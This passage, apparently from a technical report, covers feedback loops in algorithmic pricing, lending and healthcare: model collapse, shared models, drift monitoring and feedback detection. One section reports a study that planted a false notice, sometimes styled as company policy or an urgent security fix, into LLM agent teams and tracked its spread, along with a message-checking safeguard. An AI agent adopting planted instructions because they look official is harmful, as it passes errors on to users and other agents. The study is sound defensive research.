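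Governments have settled many of their claims too. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage that lets the company train its models on non-public lease data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The models can therefore still learn from rents they influenced, but more slowly.

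### When sharing is worth the lost independence

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objections to shared systems are weaker than they look. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them, so sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. This is a good reply for hiring but works less well for lending, where lenders can approve everyone who meets their standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, more people succeed under separate systems.

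They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined results of many. The pymetrics study supports this, since the researchers could test hundreds of models on the same people only because one supplier held all the models. But the test has to examine each position separately. Across all positions together, the selection rate for each racial group was at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the usual US threshold, while 10.6 percent of individual positions fell significantly below that threshold for Black applicants.

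A shared system can also be more accurate than separate ones if it combines their estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Firms that all used the average of everyone's independent estimates hired the best people, followed closely by firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that all relied on a single estimate did worst. However, a supplier would have to pay for all the separate data and models to build such an average, and the gain shrinks if the models' errors are correlated.

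Toups and colleagues found that, on most of their datasets, all three systems failed together about half as often as the best system failed. This suggests that a single shared system would need to roughly halve the best system's error rate to leave fewer people with no working system. If the separate systems' errors were independent, the shared system's error rate would need to be far lower.

Hedden and Raghavan consider lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far, and saw results only for the option they chose. Society identified the better option more often when people were split into groups that didn't share information, because an unlucky start in one group didn't put everybody off that option.

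The lender in the previous section had records of 50 past borrowers from each group and, by chance, wrongly refused about 21 of the 100 safer groups. If five such lenders pool their records, they have 250 borrowers per group and wrongly refuse only about 10 of the safer groups. They also accept fewer of the riskier groups at first, about 19 instead of 44. But all five now refuse the same 10 safer groups, so there are no new repayments from those groups to correct the error. If the five keep separate records, each makes more mistakes, but the chance that all five refuse a given safer group is about 1 in 2,500.

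Pooling is therefore better when later data will reveal the errors, as when groups that were given loans default. When the error is wrongly refusing a loan, pooling is better only if some lender keeps lending to a few of the people the shared model would reject. Improving accuracy does not solve the pricing problem, because a shared model can predict demand perfectly and still keep sellers from undercutting each other.

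## Models that learn from or act on other models' outputs

Errors can also spread between models that different firms built separately, when one model takes another's output as its input. Developers train new models on text, images or records that earlier models generated, a loop that can take months to complete. Software agents built on language models also pass conclusions to one another while they work on a task, and this loop may take seconds. Earlier sections dealt with predictions that change what people do, but in these loops an error can grow even if nobody outside them reacts to it.

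### Refitting a model on its own output

Suppose an insurer's model estimates only the share of claims that are very large, and the true share is 1 percent. The insurer fits the model to 100 real claims, uses it to generate 100 artificial ones, fits a new model to those, and keeps repeating this. There is a 37 percent chance that the first 100 claims include no large one. The fitted share is then zero, so neither that model nor any later one generates a large claim. By the tenth generation, the share has fallen to zero in about 84 percent of cases.

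No single step is biased, so the fitted share of large claims, averaged over many repetitions, stays at 1 percent in every generation. But in the long run, large claims disappear in 99 out of 100 repetitions and make up all the claims in the remaining one.

Researchers call this kind of decline "model collapse". In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Shumailov and co-authors found it in simple statistical models, image generators and language models when each generation learned only from the output of the one before. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) explain in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that rare cases tend to disappear first because generated data seldom contain them. For an insurer, those may be the most expensive cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery from a collapse nearly impossible.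 The insurer in the example would need new real claims to recover, since the generated ones no longer contain the missing information.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

However, developers usually keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters, using a chain of linear models, each trained on data generated by earlier ones.

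The simplest linear model estimates an average. Suppose the average claim is $500 and individual claims typically differ from it by $100, so the average of 100 real claims is typically off by $10. Each generated batch of 100 claims is centred on the previous model's estimate, so its average repeats that model's entire error and adds a new random error. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount to the variance of the error, which after n generations is n times the original. After 25 generations, the estimate is typically off by $50.

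If the insurer instead adds each batch to all the earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its new error moves the estimate 1/n as much. Variance depends on the square, so the batch adds 1/n² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds $12.83.

For a linear model with d features, T records per generation and noise variance σ², both sums multiply the same starting error, σ²d/(T − d − 1). The table applies this reasoning to the average claim and adds three other ways of choosing the data.

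| Data used in generation n | Error variance, as a multiple of the first | Typical error after 5 generations | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims from the latest model | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | $22.4 | $50.0 |
| n × 100 claims, all from the latest model | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | $15.1 | $19.5 |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | $12.1 | $12.7 |
| 50 new real claims and 50 from the latest model | 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … | $11.5 | $11.5 |
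| n × 100 real claims | 1/n | $4.5 | $2.0 |

The second row shows that even with a bigger data set, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, if all the data comes from the latest model.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in larger models. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories originally written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models got worse when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed equally good or improved when the new stories were added to the old. A model of molecular shapes also stayed roughly steady in quality when data accumulated. For pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different design and much less data, in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated.

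### What a mixture can and can't do

Accumulation stops the error from growing but doesn't correct it. Every generated batch repeats the $10 error from the first real batch, so the error keeps its full weight in every later estimate and the loop entrenches it.

As the last row of the table shows, twenty-five batches of real claims would have reduced the typical error to $2. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same comparison and reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stronger result, called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grow. For example, if one record in a thousand is synthetic and every synthetic record is $1,000 too high, the average is $1 too high however many records there are.

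These results are compatible with the more hopeful ones, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded, while the other researchers compare the model's quality with that of one trained on real data.

Adding new real data helps more directly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists this and accumulating data as the main remedies researchers have studied. When half of every batch is new real data, only half of the previous error carries over to the next generation, so the loop gain is 0.5. When only a tenth of the batch is real, the gain is 0.9 and the typical error settles at about $23, which is worse than keeping the old data.

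### Filtering by an outside checker

Developers rarely train on raw generated data. They usually discard whatever a person or another model judges to be poor. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a checker that only accepts or rejects. In their linear model, it accepts a generated record with features x and outcome y when

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

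Here θ_c is the checker's central estimate of the true relationship, r is how far accepted records can deviate from that estimate, and σ_c is an allowance for noise.

The filter brings outside information into the loop, so the model doesn't collapse with retraining and may improve. In one experiment, an image generator started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

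In the long run, though, the model's estimate settles on the checker's. If the insurer's checker puts the average claim at $520, the model will end up at $520 even though real claims average $500. A stricter checker changes only how quickly the model reaches that figure. Yi and colleagues found that early gains level off, and may reverse, unless the checker is unbiased. Filtering therefore replaces a growing random error with a fixed error that the filtered data will never reveal.

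### Several models that train on one another

Training on other models' output can spread knowledge as well as errors. Vu and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model on science questions, one on school mathematics and one on school science. The three copies then trained for 15 generations on data that included output from all of them. When half of each generation's data was new model output, a model that had been poor at another's subject became about as good at it as the specialist, without seeing the specialist's original data. But the three models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues predicted from theory that errors would rise as the share of generated data approached 100 percent, and their experimental results broadly matched this prediction.

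In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) identify which models collapse in a network where models learn from other models' outputs. They draw an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A stable source is one that never retrains, such as a supply of real data or a frozen model. A model is cut off if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source. They prove that, under mild conditions, the models that eventually collapse are those that are cut off and those that learn from them, directly or through other models.

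If three property-valuation services train only on one another's published estimates, their estimates will drift without limit. Suppose a fourth service trains on data that are 90 percent actual sales and 10 percent estimates from one of the three. It will drift a tenth as far, but still without limit, even though most of its data are real.

Adding a single link between models can also change the outcome for all of them. In one example from Wu and colleagues, several models learn from a frozen teacher model, and none of them collapses. If the teacher starts to learn from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and all the models collapse. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds, so it doesn't show how soon the collapse would be noticeable.

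### How an error spreads among agents

When agents work on a task together, each agent's message becomes part of what the next agent reads. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single error in such teams and tracked it from message to message. They counted an agent as having adopted the error if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it.

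Their model of how the error spreads resembles a model of infection. In each round, an agent that holds the error has probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages, and probability δ of dropping it. While few agents hold the error, each round multiplies their expected number by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). The matrix A records which agents read whose messages, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the measure of circular influence used earlier for networks of lenders. The error should therefore spread when βρ(A) > δ.

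For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if every agent reads all the others and 2 if four of them exchange messages only with the fifth. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless codeword. Their estimates imply that the number of agents repeating it initially grew by a factor of about 2.5 per round in the first arrangement and 2.3 in the second. The estimates of δ were all 0.025 or less, so agents almost never dropped the codeword. But a meaningless codeword makes no claim an agent could disagree with, so this part of the study measures copying more than belief.

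In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts no spread, but the codeword reached about 92 percent of the agents. The condition misses this spread because it detects errors that circulate and grow, and an error in a chain only has to pass each agent once. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic and don't offer it as a calibrated predictor.

The main test used six popular frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents each. The planted error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, reached every agent in five of the frameworks and 89 percent of agents in the sixth, although some teams included a reviewer. The shape of the network mainly affected how fast the error spread. It moved step by step along chains, jumped to all the workers once a central agent had adopted it, and reached everyone within three steps where all agents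 shared one conversation. In teams with a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached everybody, while one planted in a worker reached only 10 to 16 percent of the team.

This was a severe test, because the researchers put the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which agents usually obey. Agents were much better at ignoring a bare false claim that arrived as an ordinary message. Such a claim reached the final result in fewer than 12 percent of runs in nearly every setting, but in 47 percent for one framework on multi-step calculations. When the same kind of claim looked like company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. How official an error looks therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the network.

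Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that the record supports and sends contradicted ones back for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against an outside knowledge base.

The lightest setting kept the error out of the final result in an average of 89 percent of runs. The strictest did so in 94 percent, but used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per usable result. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, an average of 32 percent of runs avoided the error, and fewer than 20 percent did when the claim looked official. When the researchers left the checks on but switched off blocking and rewriting, only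 3 percent of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no safeguard.

### What the factor of 17 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied language models' shared wrong answers.) In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that checked the others' work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both. All had the same computing budget.

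The study is best known for its "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced while working, rather than how many answers were wrong. The last column of the table shows how often each team failed compared with a single agent, calculated from the share of tasks completed.

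| Arrangement | Error amplification in the work record | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, so no team could have failed even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit for teams that split a task among n agents, where any one error spoils the result. If each agent errs independently with probability p, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p. Three agents that each err 5 percent of the time fail 14.3 percent of the time as a team. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so failures of this kind could not produce a factor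 of 17. The factor was also not a significant predictor of success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

Factual errors fell by 22.7 percent on average, and by 31.4 percent on the finance tasks, when agents in a team checked one another. They rose by 4.6 percent among independent agents. Yet the teams that checked completed about as many tasks as a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents spending effort on messages instead of the task, which hurt most when each step depended on the one before. Teams also helped less on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models exceed that success rate on more tasks.

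Teams had their best result on the finance tasks, where centralised teams completed 81 percent more tasks than a single agent. Independent agents, which did not check each other's work, still completed 57 percent more than a single agent, so most of the gain seems to have come from dividing up the research.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose an agent reads an applicant's payslips and decides correctly 90 percent of the time whether the income meets a lender's minimum. If a second, equally reliable agent reads the payslips separately and makes independent mistakes, both will be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time. When they agree, they are right 98.8 percent of the time. If the second agent instead sees only the first one's message and repeats it, the answer is still right 90 percent of the time, even though the file now contains two statements supporting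 it. If two copies of the same language model read the same payslips and agreed, they would be right between 90 and 98.8 percent of the time, because their mistakes are correlated.

An outside record can help even when the agents are all alike. If the lender checks every answer against an employer's payroll data and catches 80 percent of the mistakes, the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent.

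The planted notice spread by repetition, because the later agents had nothing to compare it with. The safeguard worked much better than self-review, and it had access to a record and a knowledge base that an agent rereading its own message lacked. But like the filter for generated data, such a check can be no more accurate than the record it relies on.

Rereading catches errors that are visible in the text. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent left out something it needed in 16 to 25 percent of cases, and centralised teams did so in 8 percent. Contradictions fell to 9 percent, from between 12 and 19 percent. Calculation errors fell less, and in hybrid teams they rose, as agents passed rounding errors along. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Smit and co-authors, who found that debate doesn't reliably beat single-agent methods, such as asking the same model several times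 and taking the most common answer.

### How far this carries over to pricing and underwriting

Sales, claims and repayments are real events even when a model has influenced them, so a firm that retrains on them isn't training a model on its own output. The arithmetic of model collapse applies when a firm uses a model's output in place of a real outcome. An insurer does this if it generates artificial claims because it has too few real ones, and a lender does it if it uses reject inference, described earlier, to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid.

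For agents, the way errors spread probably carries over to underwriting better than the measured rates do. If one agent summarises an applicant's documents, a second estimates the risk and a third sets the price, the last two can detect a price that doesn't match the risk, but not a misread income unless they open the documents. Xie and colleagues planted the errors in their study, so their results don't show how often agents make such errors unprompted, and their tasks were data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. The closest test in the study by Kim and colleagues covers the work of a junior financial analyst, such as searching company filings. Researchers can mark those answers at once, whereas in underwriting the right answer may emerge years later or not at all.

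An error in the fast loop can also enter the slow one. If the lender stores the agents' summaries as case data, the next model will learn from the misread income. The lender will be able to tell from the borrower's repayments whether the loan was a good one, but not that the income on file was wrong.

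## Detecting drift that the systems themselves cause

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. A recession can cause drift in a lender's data, but so can the lender's own model, for instance by driving some applicants away. Retraining usually helps when the cause is external, but may compound the error when the model caused the drift. Most monitoring tools flag a change without showing whether the system caused it, and they often stop flagging anything once a loop has stabilized.

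### What the standard monitors compute

A lender that expects 5 of its 100 new borrowers to default within 12 months can't check that figure for a year. Meanwhile, it can check whether its applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model. The usual tool is the population stability index (PSI), something of an industry standard according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The lender sorts people into groups, for example by income or score, and computes

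PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of people in group j when the lender built the model and Pⱼ is the share now. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. If the share of applicants in a high-risk band rises from 30 to 60 percent, the PSI is 0.38.

These thresholds are rules of thumb with little statistical basis. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5 percent of the samples had a PSI below 0.25.

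Once outcomes arrive, a firm can track its prediction errors with a running sum. The best-known version, CUSUM, dates from 1954. Each period it adds the latest error e, minus an allowance k, and never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k).

An alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Random errors mostly cancel, but even small errors add up if they keep going in the same direction. If errors are measured in standard deviations, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, a lasting shift of one standard deviation sets off the alarm after about eight periods on average. Without any shift, a false alarm occurs about once in 340 periods.

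A closely related method, the Page-Hinkley test, adds up the differences between each error and the average of all errors so far, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point. The firm doesn't have to choose a target, but a slow drift also moves the average, which makes the drift harder to detect.

A firm can also track calibration, or whether predicted rates match observed ones. For example, about 10 percent of loans with a predicted default rate of 10 percent should default. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than the systems' ability to rank patients by risk.

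### Why a settled loop sets off no alarm

The single forecaster from the section on retraining, with a gain of 0.6, made errors of 60, 36 and 21.6 in its first three rounds, and a CUSUM would probably have given an alarm early. But the usual response is to retrain, and retraining takes the forecast to 250. At that point the errors are zero and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, although the outcome would be 100 without the forecaster's influence.

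In some loops, errors never rise. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated streams of 100,000 cases in which certain predictions made similar cases more common. DDM, a standard detector that responds to rising error rates, missed the feedback in every scenario, because feedback can make cases easier to predict. Another detector, ADWIN, worked well with a model that caused drift, except when the feedback was very weak. But it can't distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with an outside cause.

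*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of how a calibrated risk score can mislead. Suppose a patient's risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent treated, and doctors treat more often when the score is higher. A score of 30 percent is stable if it leads doctors to treat half of such patients, because the average of 50 and 10 is 30. The score then matches the observed rate exactly but understates the risk of leaving a patient untreated.

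Good calibration after deployment can be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on data from before deployment and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. The proof covers only a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. It still suggests that a firm should leave a newly deployed model unchanged for a while and monitor its calibration. A calibration error that appears right after deployment may be the model's own effect, and retraining would erase that evidence.

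A lender's calibration check also covers only people who got loans, so it leaves out the group with a true default rate of 8 percent and an estimated rate of 12. The check fails completely if it counts the system's own decisions as outcomes. The Actuaries Institute's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop* describes a British system that rated visa applicants green, amber or red. Officers refused more of the applicants it rated risky, and later updates to the system counted those refusals as breaches, alongside real visa violations. High ratings therefore helped produce the data that appeared to confirm them. The government dropped the system in 2020 after potential legal challenges.

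The PSI has a different weakness, which is that its value depends on the comparison date. Suppose the share of high-risk applicants rises from 30 to 60 percent over six retrainings, by five percentage points each time. If the lender resets the baseline at each retraining, every step has a PSI of about 0.01, far below the threshold, whereas the whole change has a PSI of 0.38. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, notes that the same measure can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds, and that firms can record these choices. Even against a fixed baseline, the PSI stops rising once the loop settles.

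The PSI can also raise an alarm when nobody's risk has changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for marketing. Each file now shows one more enquiry, so other lenders' models rate people as riskier. This is a hidden loop between firms, and the PSI shows only that the number of enquiries has gone up.

### Hospital models that spoil each other's data

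In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals retrain models on patients whom earlier predictions have helped. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). Vaid and colleagues varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked.

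The researchers set each model to catch 90 percent of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged. A model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 percent specificity after a single retraining, probably because some patients with clear warning signs had received extra care and survived, so the retrained model gave those signs less weight. To still catch 90 percent of deaths, it had to flag more patients who were not going to die.

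Using one model also made another less accurate. When the hospital built a model to predict death after it had begun using one for kidney injury, the new model's specificity was 8 to 15 percent lower. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer showed how kidney injury and death were connected. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

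Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They simulated doctors' responses instead of observing them, so the size of the losses in real hospitals is uncertain. But the situation does arise. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that Scotland's health service had already shown family doctors the scores from one model of emergency hospital admissions when it came to introduce the next version.

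In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. Lenders and insurers could do the same by storing the prediction, the model version and the firm's resulting action with each case. Such a log takes little effort to keep, and without it analysts have little data to study later. But if nearly everyone with a high score is treated, or refused, the log can't show what would have happened to them otherwise.

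### Random decisions and holdouts

A lender can find out by approving some applicants at random. Suppose its model predicts a default rate of p₀ and the true rate is p₁. To detect the difference at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that exists), it needs about

n = [ ( 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

loans. For a predicted rate of 10 percent and a true rate of 12, that is about 1,850 loans. If the true rate were 11 percent, it would take about 7,250. The wrongly refused group, with a predicted rate of 12 percent and a true rate of 8, would need only about 470.

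Suppose the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10 percent and each additional default costs it $3,000. If the true rate is 12 percent, 1,850 loans produce 37 additional defaults, which cost about $111,000. The time required may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. At 100 random approvals a month, the lender needs a year and a half to make the loans and another year to see the last outcomes, and by then it may have retrained its model several times. It can get an earlier indication by comparing missed payments after three months, if the loans are the same age.

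Approving applicants at random doesn't show whether the lender's own interest rates cause defaults, because those applicants pay the same rates. To test for this, the lender has to vary the terms at random too. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, developed this kind of test for predictions in general, which assigns predictions at random and checks whether outcomes differ between the groups.

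For outcome rates of 10 and 12 percent, their formula gives about 1,880 cases in each group. At that size the expected difference just reaches significance, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 3,840 cases in each group. Small effects can be practically undetectable. On a Japanese fashion website that had placed items at random, position slightly affected clicks in the men's section, but the test detected the effect only 52 percent of the time with samples of 100,000. The simple version of the test also misses effects that run in opposite directions in different groups and cancel out.

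Randomised data don't always reveal a fault sooner. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could schedule a follow-up appointment for patients with high scores. A plain CUSUM (cumulative sum) method that ignored the effect of these follow-ups was sometimes the fastest at detecting faults and sometimes among the slowest. Randomising follow-ups sped up detection when the model had become wrong about patients who got one, but slowed it when the model had become wrong about the rest, because ordinary practice already supplied more data on those patients than randomisation did.

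A firm can set up a holdout, a group of cases that its model doesn't influence at all, instead of randomising single decisions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large such a group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Women in the holdout would get ordinary care without a score. A larger holdout makes the next version of the score more accurate but leaves more women without its benefit. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6 percent. A second method gave 13,300 with almost the same expected number of cases of pre-eclampsia, so the exact size matters little. They argue that a holdout can be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm from missing scores to a small group instead of letting the score become wrong for everyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the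 field, notes that holdouts can be hard to implement.

Unlike the other monitors, a holdout provides a benchmark for measuring distortion, but it removes the influence of only one firm. Once the two forecasters with g = 0.3 have settled at 250, if one of them stops publishing, the outcome drops to 175 rather than to the undistorted level of 100. The forecaster's own holdout therefore reveals only half of the distortion.

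### A small change traced until it returns

A firm can also estimate the loop gain by changing its output slightly and measuring how much of the change appears in its next output. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small amount of random noise to each published prediction and recording the noise. Because the noise is independent of everything else, it can affect the next round of predictions only through feedback. If an extra 1.00 today raises the next prediction by 0.60 on average, the gain is 0.6. More exactly, the estimate is the covariance between the next prediction and the added noise, divided by the variance of the noise.

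The standard error of this estimate is about σ / (σᵥ√n), where σᵥ is the size of the added noise, σ is the ordinary variation in the next prediction, and n is the number of predictions. Suppose home-price estimates typically vary by $10,000 for other reasons. A standard error of 0.05 then takes 40,000 estimates with $1,000 of added noise but only 10,000 with $2,000, though the larger noise gives customers less accurate estimates. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off. Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to about 100,000 records from a search engine and used the method to recover the general shape of that feedback. The trial shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size, but not how much the search engine really had.

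The way a firm adds the noise determines which loops it can find. Random changes to the estimates for single houses mostly cancel out when the software averages 25 comparable sales, so the firm misses feedback that passes from one house to its neighbours. To measure that feedback, the firm would have to shift the estimates for whole neighbourhoods, much as Zillow's algorithm updates did by accident.

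A change in a system's output may also take more than one round to affect that system's own data. Lenders A and B from the earlier example influence only each other's data, with a strength of 0.8. If A changes its output by 1.00, its own data are unchanged after one round and change by 0.64 after two. A test that stopped after one round would measure a gain of zero instead of 0.8.

Following a single change for longer can reveal the combined gain of several firms. Suppose one of the two forecasters with g = 0.3 lowers its prediction by 10 for one round. The outcome drops by 3. Both forecasters retrain on that outcome, so the next outcome is lower by 0.3 × (3 + 3), or 1.8. The ratio of 1.8 to 3 is 0.6, the gain of the whole loop. With three forecasters, the first drop would still be 3, but the second would be 2.7 and the ratio 0.9. The first drop therefore reflects only the forecaster's own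 influence, while the ratio of each drop to the one before gives the gain of the whole loop. Later drops are harder to detect because they are smaller. If other influences move the outcome by about 5 at random, the forecaster needs about 22 trials to detect the drop of 3 and about 60 to detect the drop of 1.8. The calculation also assumes that all the forecasters retrain at the same pace.

For yes-or-no predictions, Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the CheckerBoard method. It divides cases into groups, predicts yes for some groups and no for the others regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever the prediction favours them, there is feedback. The researchers added feedback to real data on loans and drinking water, and the method found nearly all of it except the weakest. Across their experiments, it gave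 false alarms in at most 20 percent of runs. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraud.

CheckerBoard works by making deliberate mistakes, which may be unacceptable for loans or medical care. It also worked less well when an ordinary model handled a quarter or more of the cases, because that model had already brought the data close to a stable state. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that a firm must look for this kind of drift before the loop settles. After that, the firm can still measure the gain by making a planned change, but only if the change is large enough to move the data.

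All these methods need at least one full cycle of the feedback loop. That may take a day for a shop that learns from daily sales, but house sales take months, loan defaults a year or more, and some injury claims several years.

### Prices and errors that move together

Another sign of a link between firms is that their prices or prediction errors move together. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 percent power takes about 85 independent observations, and detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780. Collecting 85 observations takes three months with daily prices and seven years with monthly default rates.

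Firms' prices may also move together because the firms face the same costs, customers or economy. An analyst can subtract the effects of known causes, such as wholesale prices, and compare only what remains. But prices that change slowly can look correlated by chance. If each of two unrelated series carries 90 percent of its deviation from its average into the next period, the analyst needs about 810 observations to test for correlation as reliably as with 85 independent ones.

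A seller that varies its own prices at random can avoid most of these problems. It draws the changes independently every day, so they should be uncorrelated with a rival's prices on the same day, whatever happens to costs. If they are correlated, the two sellers' experiments probably follow a common schedule, which can raise prices even when neither seller intends it. If the rival's prices follow the changes a day or a week later, the rival's software is reacting to them. This test costs little more than the experiments, which cost 0.14 percent of revenue in the earlier two-seller example.

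Correlation tests work poorly for lending. If two lenders wrongly refuse the same people, neither can observe whether those people would have repaid, so the shared mistake doesn't appear in either lender's residuals. A correlation can also be zero even when a loop exists, for example if one firm responds after a delay that the analyst didn't check.

### Slower recovery from shocks

A loop takes longer to recover from disturbances as its gain, g, approaches 1. Suppose each round's deviation from the usual level is g times the previous one plus fresh noise. The variance of the deviations is then the noise variance divided by 1 − g², and a shock loses half its size after ln(0.5)/ln(g) rounds.

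| Gain | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Half-life of a shock, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 |

A firm can estimate g from the correlation between each deviation and the next, without experimenting or knowing anything about its rivals. If a third forecaster joins the two with g = 0.3, this correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in everyone's records, even though no forecaster's own influence has changed.

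The main drawback is the time it takes to collect enough data. With 50 rounds, the standard error is about 0.11 at a gain of 0.6, so the firm can only just tell a gain of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Fifty daily rounds take less than two months, but fifty quarterly retrainings take more than 12 years, and the market is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Slow recovery can also have an outside cause. Defaults stay high for a while after a recession with or without feedback, so a rise in the estimate doesn't prove there is a loop, though it is a reason to run a planned change.

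A loop with a low gain can entrench an error and still recover quickly from small disturbances, so a test for slow recovery won't detect the entrenchment. The two sellers who left each other's prices out of their demand estimates recovered from small price errors almost at once but kept charging the joint-monopoly price. The test also doesn't suit loops with a gain near −1. Their variance grows too, but the deviations alternate in sign instead of fading slowly, so an analyst has to look for a strong negative correlation between successive deviations.

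### A monitoring plan for a shop's pricing system

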